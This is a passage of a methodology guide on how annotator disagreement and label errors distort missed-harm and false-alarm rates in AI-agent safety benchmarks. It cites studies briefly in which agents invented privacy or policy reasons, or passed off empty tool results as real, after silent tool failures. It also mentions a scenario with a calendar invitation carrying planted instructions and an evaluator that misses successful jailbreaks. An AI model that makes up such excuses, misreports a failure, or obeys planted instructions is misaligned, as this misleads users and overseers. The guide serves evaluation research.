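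Estimates of the limit are uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) concludes that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments, cannot be removed because annotators vary in their labels. The figure depends heavily on the method. For the most accurate of five models, the unavoidable share of the error is 39% with one estimator and 101% with another. The higher figure would mean that the model has already reached the limit. More annotators per item narrow the range.

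## Collecting labels and having experts check a sample

An evaluator rarely knows the mislabelled shares a and b in advance. Collecting labels carefully keeps these shares small, and experts can check a sample of cases to estimate how large they still are. The evaluator can also use the expert check to estimate the agent's true error rates directly, provided the sample includes cases where the agent and the label agree.

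### Collecting the labels

Labelling starts with written instructions that define what annotators should judge, because even careful annotators will disagree if they are judging different things. A short trial on cases from outside the benchmark shows where the instructions are unclear. Im (2026) followed most of a good procedure in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations in which the agents could change an airline's or a shop's records, and two annotators labelled 120 of these conversations. The annotators practised on one conversation from outside the sample before freezing the instructions.

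Annotators also need to see everything the agent could see. In an audit, Im found that the software preparing the annotators' files was cutting off long tool results, and fixed it before labelling began. Elsewhere in the study, the same kind of fault had already led an automated checker to reject a valid change to an order five times, because the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result and the checker received only the first 800. Human annotators given the same truncated text might well have said "hold", and an agent's correct decision to proceed would then have been counted as a missed harm.

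Each case needs at least three annotators, working separately. Two can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it by vote. If each annotator is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, two annotators disagree on 18% of cases, while the majority of three is wrong on only 2.8%. An evaluator also usually needs at least three annotators to estimate each one's error rates without an answer key. Im labeled 120 conversations with one colleague from the same company, and they disagreed on at least one question in 62 of them. They settled these disagreements in a meeting and wrote down a justification for each decision, which is a reasonable way to reach a label, but no third person judged the disputes.

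A majority vote removes only the errors that annotators make separately. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts about anxiety, two annotators labelled 1,000 posts and agreed on 511. The first author reviewed even the agreed posts, a second author checked each proposed label, and they changed 120 of the 511 (23.5%). Both annotators had put 96 of these 120 posts in a leftover category, and the reviewers moved 57 of the 96 to one other category because of a single rule about news reports. Both annotators seem to have misread the guidelines in the same way, and a third annotator with the same training would probably have done so too.

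Annotators should not see the agent's decision or any automated verdict on it. If they do, some labels will follow the agent's decision and share its errors. Suppose an agent misses 10 of 100 harms, and otherwise perfect annotators label half of those missed cases as safe to proceed because they see that the agent proceeded. The evaluator then counts 5 misses in the 95 cases labelled "hold", and the missed-harm rate appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. Studies of medical tests can have the same problem. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* tells readers to ask whether those who established the diagnosis were "blinded to results of the test being evaluated".

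A human annotator's agreement with an automated judge can look excellent when the annotator sees the judge's labels. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested how agents answered users after a tool had silently returned nothing useful. A language model judge classified each answer by whether the agent admitted the failure, presented the empty result as real information, or invented a privacy or policy reason for not helping. A human annotator checked 30 of the judge's labels while able to see them and agreed with all 30 (kappa 1.00). In a second round, the annotator labeled each answer before seeing the judge's label, and the two agreed on 29 of 32 answers (kappa 0.85).

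The two rounds used different answers, so blinding may not explain the whole drop. The judge had marked half of the second sample as invented policy reasons, a class absent from the first. With those answers excluded, the annotator agreed with the judge on 30 of 30 answers when the label was visible and 14 of 16 when it was hidden. Chance would produce a gap like this about one time in nine, so it is weak evidence of how far visible labels sway people. The first round still has little value as a check, because an annotator who copied the judge would also have scored 30 out of 30. Singh concedes that it mainly shows the classes are easy to tell apart, and it may not show even that.

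File names can also reveal the right answer to annotators. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave agents small tasks in which they should either act or ask a question, and used a fixed rule to decide when a supervisor should have intervened. Two people checked the rule by labelling 60 episodes. One was the first author, who could see episode identifiers that ended in a code for the right answer. The author reports not having noticed the code, but nobody can verify this, so the resulting kappa of 0.933 is hard to interpret. Zavattari and colleagues disclose the problem and give more weight to the other annotator, whose files had meaningless identifiers. The names of the task types in AgentBoundary gave a similar clue.

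Hiding the agent's decision from annotators is simple if each case is a proposed action that they can judge before anything happens. It is harder with complete transcripts, in which the agent has already acted. Im's annotators had to see the agent's actions to judge its conduct, but they did not see the model's identity, the benchmark's stored answers or any automated verdict. An evaluator who needs a hold-or-proceed label can cut each transcript just before the action and ask annotators what the agent should do next.

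### What to ask and what to keep

A single question about whether the agent should hold can combine several judgments. Im asked three questions: whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, whether it complied with the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the records or leave them alone. An agent that gets the customer's confirmation but then changes the wrong item passes on policy and fails on the other two. The annotators' first-round kappas were 0.69 for the request, 0.32 for policy and 0.48 for the change to the records, so they agreed least about policy, which a single overall question would not have shown. For a proposed action, an evaluator might ask whether the user authorized it, whether a rule forbids it, and whether anyone could undo it.

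After the poor result on the policy question, Im's two annotators met and agreed to count an agent as compliant if it had corrected its own mistake by the end of the conversation. They then labelled the question again separately. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa slipped from 0.32 to 0.31 because both now said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. They had decided beforehand to hold only one meeting. Annotators who keep meeting until they reach a target may just be learning each other's habits.

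Asking separate questions can add errors if the evaluator combines the answers mechanically. Im counted a conversation as correct overall only if all three answers were yes. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a conversation that should get three yeses will get them only 86% of the time. It is probably safer to also ask for the hold-or-proceed verdict and use the other answers to explain it.

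Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one they have to guess, and their guesses enter the answer key as ordinary labels. The option needs a careful definition, because an agent's uncertainty about an action is often a good reason for it to hold. In DelegationBench's "final report" scenario, for example, the label should be "hold", since the agent ought to ask which file the user means. "Cannot tell" is for cases where the annotator doesn't know whether the agent should ask, for instance because a policy allows small purchases and the guidelines don't say whether $40 is small.

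Im's guidelines allowed "not applicable" for each question, and the adjudication could have left a case unresolved, although it never did. An evaluator who leaves out unresolved cases should report how many beside the results, because leaving them out can change a benchmark considerably. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) started with 50 knee X-rays. The original labels put 25 in the lowest arthritis grade and 25 in the grades that count as arthritis, but a new panel of radiologists placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade that falls between those. The researchers excluded these 23 from their main analysis, which left 21 positive images and only 6 negative ones.

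Finally, the evaluator should keep every annotator's original answers after adjudication. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for signs of stroke in head scans, two readers labelled the scans independently, but the dataset kept only their consensus. The researchers could not calculate how well the readers had agreed, so they had to assume a range of error rates to see how label error would affect the software's results. Im kept the original answers and could repeat the comparison of automated evaluators using only the labels on which the annotators had initially agreed. The main conclusions held, but the evaluators' ranking on policy compliance changed, and Im makes no claim about that ranking.

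The reasons for adjudicated labels are worth keeping too. In *Beyond the Keyword*, reviewers decided the final label for 489 posts on which the annotators had disagreed. The final label matched the first annotator's in 164 cases, the second's in 245 and neither's in 80, but the reviewers can't say why because they didn't record their reasons.

Keeping the original answers also lets an evaluator correct clear mistakes openly. The second annotator in the study by Zavattari and colleagues also labelled a separate set of 60 episodes, and pressed the wrong key for three verdicts. Correcting them raised kappa between that annotator and the rule from .791 to .921, which removed more than half of the apparent disagreement. Zavattari and colleagues report both values. This is good practice because people are more likely to recheck a verdict that contradicts the rule, so a mistyped verdict that happens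 to match it will probably stay in the data.

### Sampling from all four cells

Even a careful procedure will leave some wrong labels. To estimate how many, the evaluator can sort the benchmark into four cells by reference label and agent decision, have experts re-label a random sample from each cell, and scale the results up to the full set.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 cases. Holding is right in 1,000 and proceeding in the other 1,000. The agent and the labels are each wrong in 10% of each group, and their errors are independent. The evaluator sees only the number of cases in each cell. Assume for now that the experts never make mistakes. They re-label 82 cases from each of the two large cells and 60 from each of the two small ones. The table gives the results they would get on average.

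| Label | Agent | Cases in cell | Re-labelled | Experts say hold | Cases each one stands for | Estimated cases where holding is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Held | 820 | 82 | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| Hold | Proceeded | 180 | 60 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Proceed | Held | 180 | 60 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Proceed | Proceeded | 820 | 82 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the experts re-label n of the N cases in a cell and say "hold" for h of them, holding is right in an estimated N × h/n cases in that cell. Across the four cells, these estimates add up to 1,000 cases. The agent proceeded in 90 + 10 of them, so its estimated missed-harm rate is 10%, which is the true rate. The same calculation with the experts' "proceed" answers gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. Measured against the original labels, both rates are 18%. The check also gives the mislabelled shares, a and b. Holding is right in an estimated 900 of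 the 1,000 hold-labelled cases, so a is 10%, and b is calculated the same way.

The weights are essential because the evaluator deliberately over-sampled disagreements. Pooling the 284 re-labelled cases without weights would give an apparent missed-harm rate of 22%, since the agent proceeded in 31 of the 142 cases where the experts say "hold". That is worse than the uncorrected figure. Im sampled 120 conversations by type of customer service, safeguards in force and pattern of disagreement among the automated evaluators, then weighted the labelled conversations in the same way to represent all 2,160.

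This method doesn't need to assume that the agent's errors and the label errors are independent. Suppose that 60 of the agent's 100 misses carry a wrong "proceed" label because the annotators overlooked the same dangers as the agent. These 60 cases bring the last cell to 870. A random sample of 87 from that cell would contain 6 of them on average. With 6 in the sample, each standing for 10 cases, the estimated missed-harm rate would still be 10%. The distortion formulas needed an assumption about how the two sets of errors were related, but here the experts estimate the overlap by checking a sample of the cases in which both the agent and the label could be wrong.

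The estimate is also most sensitive to what the experts find in the last cell. If they happened to find two hidden misses there instead of one, the estimated missed-harm rate in the original example would rise from 10% to 10.9%, so the result needs an interval that reflects the size of the expert sample. An evaluator who cares most about missed harms should re-label as many cases from this cell as the budget allows.

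*Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026) uses nearly this design in a study of white blood cells. Hospital specialists reviewed every image on which a model and the reference label disagreed, plus a random sample of training images on which they agreed, spread across the types of blood cell. With only two labels, these groups would be the four cells of a table comparing the labels with the model's answers. For each disagreement, the specialists decided whether the label was wrong, the model was wrong, or both answers were defensible. In an agent benchmark, it would be better to shuffle the sampled cases together and have the experts label them without seeing the original label or the agent's decision. The evaluator can then work out whether the label or the agent was wrong.

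### When the experts are wrong

The check estimates the agent's error rate against the experts' labels rather than the annotators'. If the experts in the example mislabeled 3% of harmful cases and 3% of harmless ones, independently of the agent's errors, the estimated missed-harm rate would be 12.4% instead of 10%. If they overlooked the same dangers as the agent, the estimate would be too low.

A difference between experts and annotators also doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong. In the study of knee X-rays, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, the new panel moved 5 of the 25 images originally graded as free of arthritis into the grades that count as arthritis, and moved none the other way. The original labels may have missed some disease. But the panel also gave higher grades overall, averaging 1.43 against 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers could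 not rule out that it simply had a lower threshold for calling a knee arthritic.

Experts on AI agents could differ from annotators in the same way. Security engineers might want an agent to ask before sharing any file, while the office workers who wrote the labels would be happy for it to share most files without asking. The check would then find a large mislabelled share b, but much of b would come from this difference in standards. Giving the experts the same written target as the annotators reduces this risk. Having at least two experts label each sampled case independently shows how much they disagree with each other, although it won't reveal a mistake they all make.

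### Re-checking only the disagreements

Expert time is expensive, and most cases where the agent and the label agree are probably fine, so an evaluator might send experts only the disagreements. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as accepting the result as correct when the new test and the imperfect reference agree, and using a further test to decide when they disagree.

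A tenth of the benchmark above has 100 cases where holding is right and 100 where proceeding is right. The agent and the labels are again each wrong 10% of the time in both directions. Of the 200 cases, 100 are labelled "hold", and the agent proceeded in 18 of these, so the raw missed-harm rate is 18%. Experts who never err check the 18 and find that 9 are real misses. In the other 9, the agent was right and the label was wrong, so they change those labels to "proceed". They also check the 18 cases labelled "proceed" in which the agent held, and change 9 of those labels to "hold". There are still 100 cases labelled "hold", but only 9 are misses, so the re-checked rate is 9%.

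The true missed-harm rate is 10%. The tenth miss is wrongly labelled "proceed", which matches what the agent did, so no expert reviews it. Reviewing only disagreements can correct labels that wrongly count against the agent, but it can't find errors the labels hide. Even with perfect experts, all the remaining label mistakes therefore make the agent look better than it is.

The re-check removes most of the distortion and leaves an error of one percentage point, but that error grows when the agent and the annotators overlook the same things. Suppose six of the agent's ten misses are also mislabelled, and the labels are otherwise as accurate as before. The experts see only the other four misses. The re-check then makes the estimate less accurate, because it moves the rate from 13%, which is 3 points too high, to about 4%, which is 6 points too low.

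By 2001, some medical researchers had claimed that discrepant analysis gives less biased estimates of specificity for DNA tests for infections than direct comparison with laboratory cultures. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 2001) rejected this claim and called the method "biased" and "unscientific". The figures above show how the claim could be right when the errors are independent, since 9% is much closer to 10% than 18% is. The claim fails when enough of the errors are shared, and an evaluator who examines only disagreements cannot tell how many are. AI agents may well share their annotators' errors, so it seems better to follow Hadgu's caution.

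Medical authorities have mostly sided with Hadgu. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to the problems of discrepant resolution and devotes an appendix to an example. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, likewise finds that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

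Leaderboards add a further problem because the corrected labels depend on which agent's disagreements the experts reviewed. Suppose the evaluator reuses the labels from the example with six shared misses to score a second agent. This agent also has true error rates of 10%, but its errors are unrelated to those of the first agent or the annotators. Its measured missed-harm rate would be about 11%, compared with 4% for the first agent. Because the agents have the same true error rates, this gap comes entirely from the choice of cases to review.

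Disagreements are still worth investigating because they are the quickest way to find bad labels and unclear scenarios. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, ran additional tests on many of the samples where the panel and the reference disagreed. It reported the results but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance. An evaluator who can't check the agreements can likewise investigate the disagreements and report the findings without changing the raw rates.

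### A simulation and a real re-check

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* demonstrates the effects with a simulation of 100 documents, 31 of which are positive. Two simulated people label each document, and a third decides when they disagree. Each person is right 80% of the time. One simulated model has an 84% chance of being right, and another has a 76% chance. The table shows the share of positive documents that each model appears to miss.

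| Labels used for scoring | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 19% | 23% |
| The original human labels | 37% | 37% |
| Disagreements corrected with the truth | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreements corrected by a fourth person | no valid figure | 20% |

The original labels make both models look much worse than they are and hide the difference between them. The institute concludes that correcting only the disagreements makes models look better than they are. In this run, that is true of the worse model's miss rate but not of the better model's. The missing figure is missing because the code mistakenly scored the better model on the truth-corrected labels a second time instead of on the fourth person's labels.

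With 31 positive documents, each document changes a miss rate by about three points, so one run can't establish much. The expected rates, averaged over many such datasets, support the institute's conclusion more firmly. Correcting the disagreements with the truth would lower the better model's miss rate from 16% to about 14%, and the worse model's from 24% to about 21%.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) re-checked disagreements in a real evaluation. The leaderboard, run by the research group FAR.AI, compares how easily language models can be manipulated into helping with weapons or cyberattacks. An automated evaluator decides whether each attempt, known as a jailbreak, succeeded. To test the evaluator, five members of the group's security-testing team labelled 600 attempts. The system under test is the evaluator, not an agent. It misses a case when it fails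 to flag a successful jailbreak, and raises a false alarm when it flags an unsuccessful one.

Measured against the original labels, the evaluator missed 74 of 260 successful jailbreaks (28.5%) and raised 10 false alarms on 340 unsuccessful ones (2.9%). Reviewers then re-labelled all 84 disagreements. They saw the request and the response, but not the evaluator's verdict or the original label. They reversed 18 labels, which lowered the miss rate to 23.6% (58 of 246) and the false-alarm rate to 2.3% (8 of 354). Timm and colleagues publish both sets of figures.

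The review caught some mistakes. For GPT-5.5, the first labels recorded 5 successful jailbreaks in 100 attempts, and the evaluator appeared to have missed all five. The reviewers decided that none of the five had succeeded, so the evaluator had not missed any. This is an extreme example of how label errors distort results when harms are rare.

But nobody re-checked the 516 cases on which the evaluator and the first label agreed. Of these, 330 were labelled as failed jailbreaks. If 17 of the 330 (about 5%) had actually succeeded, the miss rate would return to 28.5%. An error rate of 5% is plausible, because kappa on the cases that two annotators labelled was 0.80, which implies that they disagreed on roughly one case in ten.

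The final rates also describe only the 600 sampled attempts. All 58 remaining misses came from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For these models, Timm and colleagues had sampled roughly equal numbers of attempts that the evaluator flagged and attempts that it didn't. After the review, 188 of the 194 flagged attempts and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones counted as successful jailbreaks. If the evaluator flags only 20% of all attempts on these two models, each unflagged attempt in the sample should count almost four times as much as a flagged one, and the evaluator would miss about 54% of jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than the evaluator found. A blind review of a random sample of the 516 agreements, with each group weighted by its size in the full test, would give a better estimate of how many it missed.

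## Scoring the same agent against different annotators

An expert check takes time and money, but an evaluator can run a cheaper test with existing data. The evaluator keeps the agent's decisions fixed and recounts the errors against different sets of labels in turn: each annotator's, the majority's, and any other defensible set, such as the benchmark owner's. The evaluator then reports the lowest and highest missed-harm rate (M) and false-alarm rate (F) beside the main figures.

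The resulting range shows how much a result depends on whose labels the evaluator used, and that dependence can be large. The range is not a confidence interval, and it can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Two answer keys for SteerBench-Work

SteerBench-Work's 30 model conditions have a pooled missed-harm rate of 1.0% and a false-alarm rate of 28.1% when scored against the owner's key. Against the majority of the three raters, the pooled rates are 0.36% and 41.1%. The majority matched the key on 93 of the 106 scenarios, so changing 13 labels raises the false-alarm rate by 13 percentage points even though the models' behavior is unchanged.

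The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the raters' labels differed from the key's. Suppose that in all 13 disputed scenarios the key's label is "hold" and the raters' is "proceed". The hold-labelled scenarios then fall from 50 to 37. With 30 conditions, the chances to miss a harm fall from 1,500 to 1,110, and a miss rate of 0.36% means 4 misses instead of 15. The models must therefore have proceeded 11 times on the disputed scenarios and held the other 379 times. Under the raters' labels those 379 holds are false alarms, which raises the total from 471 to 850. The chances to raise a false alarm grow from 1,677 to 2,067, so the false-alarm rate is 41.1%, which matches the published figure. No other split of the 13 labels gives both rates, but confirming this reconstruction would require the raters' individual labels.

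The results by scenario type are also consistent with this. The models were right on 98.5% of the famous incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors, which reverse the evidence. Under the raters' labels, this gap of 34.6 points shrinks to about 4. If all 13 disputed labels are holds, the score on the mirrors can't change, because the key labels every mirror "proceed". The gap would then have to shrink through a drop in the score on the incidents to about 68%, which would happen if the raters rejected the key's label on about 8 of the 24 incidents.

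Models err far more often by holding than by proceeding under either set of labels, and the imbalance is larger under the raters' labels. But another of the benchmark's main findings, that models do much worse on the mirrors than on the incidents, depends almost entirely on the key. Serdar and Mertayak report that this gap narrows under the raters' labels, although their abstract gives only the scores under the key.

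All 13 disagreements went in the same direction, which would happen only about once in 4,000 times if they were slips equally likely to go either way, so the raters seem to have applied a more lenient standard than the owner. The models' decisions on these scenarios matched the owner's labels 97% of the time, but this is weak support for the key because AgentDock wrote both the key and the prompt, which includes an instruction to ask a person when an action is external, destructive, sensitive or costly.

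If the raters are right, 13 of the 50 hold labels are wrong. But if the models' errors are independent of the key's, their low missed-harm rate against the key is consistent with less than one wrong hold label. For the raters to be right, the models would have to be too cautious in almost all the same cases as the key.

The raters' labels are not clearly better than the key's. Most of the 11 decisions to proceed probably concern one scenario, a calendar invitation with planted instructions, which Serdar and Mertayak describe as the main hold case that models get wrong. If a majority of raters did approve the action in that scenario, the key's label looks more sensible than theirs.

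An evaluator can also re-score after removing scenarios with a known fault. Serdar and Mertayak did this twice:

| Labels and scenarios | Missed-harm rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's key, all 106 scenarios | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Raters' majority, all 106 scenarios | 0.36% | 41.1% |
| Owner's key, without two mirrors that may leave business preconditions unstated | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| Owner's key, without 17 scenarios that have an automatic risk flag | 1.25% | 19.4% |

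In the last row, the benchmark's software added the risk flag because it found certain keywords, in two cases inside the name of a signed audit tool. Only seven of the 17 scenarios have a "proceed" label, but judging from the totals, these seven produced about 40% of false alarms. Across the four rows, the highest false-alarm rate is more than twice the lowest, while the missed-harm rate stays below 1.3%.

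### Three annotators in DelegationBench

DelegationBench has no answer key from the owner, but Pochampally scored each model separately against each of the three student annotators. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the same one of the four responses as annotator A on 60.4% of trials, as annotator B on 52.7% and as annotator C on 77.9%. If it had been scored against only one annotator, the model could have looked mediocre or quite good, depending on which annotator was used.

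These figures also count disagreements about why an agent should hold, which don't affect M or F. Pochampally gives M and F only against the majority (36.5% and 20.0% for Sonnet 5), but we can use counts to set limits on them for each annotator. Sonnet 5 acted in 55.8% of trials, the equivalent of 87 of the 156 scenarios. Annotator B chose "act" on 61. Even if Sonnet 5 acted on all of those, it also acted on the equivalent of at least 26 of the 95 scenarios where B wanted it to hold, so its missed-harm rate against B is at least 27%.

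For annotator C, who chose "act" on 76 scenarios, the useful limit is the upper one. Disagreement on 22.1% of trials is equivalent to about 34 scenarios, and the misses must outnumber the false alarms by 11, so there can be at most 23 misses among C's 80 hold cases, or 28%. The full range for the miss rate is 27% to 53% against B's labels and 14% to 28% against C's. Pochampally has released the labels and the models' decisions, so anyone can replace these ranges with exact rates.

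### Why rankings can survive when levels do not

Switching annotators changes the ten models' ranking much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the models' rankings is .891 for annotators A and B, .830 for A and C, and .976 for B and C, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The same three models come top under all three annotators.

Switching from annotator A to annotator C raises every model's agreement by 6.6 to 17.5 points, with an average of 12.4. Only differences between these increases can change the models' ranking. They are mostly smaller than the gaps between the models, but they still move some models several places. GPT-5.6 Sol gains the least and falls from fourth to eighth, while Claude Opus 4.8 gains 16.6 points and climbs from seventh to fourth. Even with a correlation of .830, the choice of annotator can matter a lot to someone deciding between those two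 models.

Scores shift together when models make the same choices on the disputed cases. In DelegationBench, the ten models agree with each other about whether to act more than the annotators do (Krippendorff's alpha of .685 against .543). In SteerBench-Work, 18 of the 30 conditions held on every hold-labelled scenario, including all 13 disputed ones. If the reconstruction is right, each of these conditions gains 13 false alarms under the raters' labels, so their order by false-alarm rate stays the same, but the rates themselves change a lot. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning, first on the leaderboard, goes from 8 false alarms in 56 scenarios (14.3%) to 21 in 69 (30.4%).

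Random label errors can also shift every model the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) estimates each language model's threshold for acting, meaning how large an action's net benefit, as calculated from annotators' ratings, has to be before the model will act. Simulated annotation errors at the observed rate lowered every threshold but left the models' rankings almost intact, with correlations above 0.98. Qwen3-32B's threshold fell from just above zero to just below, so it could no longer be called cautious on the basis of a positive threshold, even though its rank hardly moved.

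*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability (whether models stay in the same order when evaluation conditions change) from absolute reliability (whether their scores stay the same). Absolute reliability is never higher than relative reliability. A benchmark can therefore be reliable enough to show which of two agents is better but too unreliable to show whether either meets a pass mark, such as 5% missed harms.

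### When rankings change

Changing the annotators can reorder models whose scores are close. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared six models' win rates, the shares of comparisons in which people preferred their answers, under crowd workers and under experts. Changing the judges shifted individual models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The paper estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. For the six-model leaderboard, the chance that at least one model changes position is 28%, and it grows as more models score in the same range. A ranking that stays the same under different annotators may therefore show only that no two models were close. The 4.3-point threshold is specific to that paper's data, but an evaluator can calculate the equivalent for any benchmark from the spread of the models' shifts.

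Two models can also swap ranks if they choose differently on the disputed cases. Scored against SteerBench-Work's key, DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning has the fewest false alarms, 6, and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning has 7. GPT-5.4 mini also proceeded on three of the scenarios labelled "hold", and DeepSeek on one. If the raters would have allowed all four of those decisions, GPT-5.4 mini has 17 false alarms under their labels and DeepSeek has 18.

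Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, ranked four detection programs for each of four image-recognition tasks, using individual annotators' labels and several answer keys that combined them. In three of the tasks, the ranking changed with the labels used. In the task of finding blood vessels in retinal images, one program came last under one annotator's labels and second under the other's. In the task of outlining landslides, the annotators drew much the same outlines, and every answer key gave the same ranking.

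Combining annotators' labels can produce a ranking that no single annotator's labels produce. Thirteen people marked fissures in an aerial photograph, and scoring the programs against each person's labels gave only two rankings, both with the same program first. A key made from the pixels that at least three quarters of the people had marked put a different program first. Keys that require agreement also tended to overstate performance, because they keep the obvious features and drop the doubtful ones. Lampert and colleagues therefore recommend testing against several keys.

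DelegationBench shows a similar pattern. Every model agrees with the majority more often than it agrees with the three annotators on average, partly because the majority score leaves out the seven scenarios without a majority. The majority score therefore can't replace the range of scores across annotators.

An evaluator can measure how much a ranking of agents depends on the annotators by repeating it with different subsets of them. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines ranking stability this way, using Kendall's tau-b, a correlation based on how many pairs of agents keep their order. Stability equals 1 if the choice of annotators never changes the ranking. Naming the agents that swap places is at least as useful to a reader, since a swap at the top matters more than one at the bottom.

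### When no rate is meaningful

Scoring the same agent against different annotators sometimes shows that an evaluator has no usable answer key. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three trained annotators when someone should have interrupted a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. For each action, the annotators could say that the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something, but they were instructed that interruptions should be the exception.

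The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action got flags from all three, and only six got flags from two. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated without regard to the type of interruption, was .047, barely above chance.

An automatic monitor that flagged exactly the same six actions as the second annotator would miss 5 of the 8 necessary interruptions (63%) under the first annotator's labels and raise false alarms on 3 of the other 48 actions (6%). Under the third annotator's labels, it would miss all 15 necessary interruptions and raise false alarms on 6 of the other 41 actions (15%). A missed-harm rate between 63% and 100% is little help in judging the monitor, especially since the monitor flags exactly the same actions as a trained person following the instructions.

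A majority vote wouldn't solve the benchmark's problem, because it would leave only six hold cases, none of them unanimous and each worth 17 percentage points of the missed-harm rate. Modgil considered scoring the study's automatic detectors against these six actions but decided against it, because the set emerged only after the detectors' results were known and might have favoured some of them. For the same reason, an evaluator doing any re-scoring should list the alternative keys before looking at the scores. Pochampally likewise fixed the analysis plan before examining the third student's labels.

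The study is small, and a single run can't show how much people disagree about interruptions in general. Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with a clearer brief. The scoring also counts two people who flag neighbouring actions as disagreeing, even if the same problem worried them both. Annotators might agree more if they were asked whether the agent needed help at some point in a stretch of ten actions.

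Modgil's later erratum doesn't affect these results. It corrects the explanation of why one type of detector, based on a simulated level of frustration, kept firing once it had started. The annotators' labels did not involve that detector.

### Worst-case bounds

Re-scoring tests the agent only against answer keys that annotators wrote. An evaluator can also ask how far the missed-harm and false-alarm rates could move if any k or fewer labels were wrong. This assumes nothing about the annotators beyond that limit.

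Suppose a benchmark has 50 hold-labelled and 50 proceed-labelled cases. The agent misses 5 harms and raises 10 false alarms, so M is 10% and F is 20%. The single label change that raises M most is to relabel as "hold" a permitted action that the agent carried out. This adds a miss and a hold case, and M becomes 6/51, or 11.8%. The change that lowers M most is to relabel one of the misses as "proceed", which gives 4/49, or 8.2%. With x misses among H hold-labelled cases, repeating these changes k times gives:

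lowest M = (x − k) / (H − k)

highest M = (x + k) / (H + k)

The formulas for F are the same, with false alarms replacing misses and proceed-labelled cases replacing hold-labelled cases. They apply as long as the rates stay below about one half and there are enough cases of the right kind to relabel. If k exceeds the number of errors, the lowest rate is 0.

| Labels that may be wrong | Missed-harm rate | False-alarm rate |
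|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to 1 | 8.2% to 11.8% | 18.4% to 21.6% |
| Up to 3 | 4.3% to 15.1% | 14.9% to 24.5% |
| Up to 5 | 0% to 18.2% | 11.1% to 27.3% |

The two highest rates in a table row can't occur together, because reaching either one takes all the permitted label changes. If three changes raise M to 15.1%, F rises only to 21.3%, because the agent's 10 false alarms are now divided by 47 cases.

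Five wrong labels in 100 would be a good result for most annotation projects, yet with that many errors the missed-harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. This range is much wider when harms are rare. With 10 cases labelled "hold", 90 labelled "proceed" and the same starting rates, three wrong labels allow a missed-harm rate from 0% to 31%, but a false-alarm rate only from 17% to 23%.

Comparisons between agents can be less sensitive to label errors than the rates themselves. If two agents made the same choice on a case, changing its label affects both equally. If they chose differently, changing the label shifts the difference in their correct-decision counts by two. An agent that leads by more than 2k correct decisions therefore stays ahead in overall accuracy whichever k labels are wrong. This guarantee doesn't extend to M or F alone.

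Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful because they allow for errors in any label, including ones nobody doubts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning missed none of SteerBench-Work's 50 hold cases. If any 13 labels could be wrong, its missed-harm rate could be as high as 21% (13/63). If only the 13 disputed labels can change, and the reconstruction is right, its missed-harm rate stays at 0% and its false-alarm rate lies between 14.3% and 30.4%. These narrower bounds rely on the undisputed labels being correct.

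An expert check can also tighten the bounds by estimating how many labels of each kind are wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the true error rates a new test could have when researchers know the accuracy of the reference test but not whether the two tests make errors on the same cases. The possible pairs of false-negative and false-positive rates form a line segment, along which the two rates rise or fall together.

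The first example shows why. Suppose exactly 5 of its 50 hold labels and 5 of its 50 proceed labels are wrong. There are then still 50 cases where holding is right and 50 where proceeding is right. The agent proceeded 45 times in all: on its 5 apparent misses and on 40 of the permitted actions. Since proceeding is right in 50 cases, it must have raised exactly five more false alarms than it missed harms, whichever labels are wrong. The true false-alarm rate f is therefore always 10 points higher than the true missed-harm rate m:

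- If the agent was right on all ten mislabelled cases, m is 0% and f is 10%.
- If its errors are independent of the label errors, m is about 1% and f about 11%.
- If it made the same mistake as the annotators on all ten, m is 20% and f is 30%.

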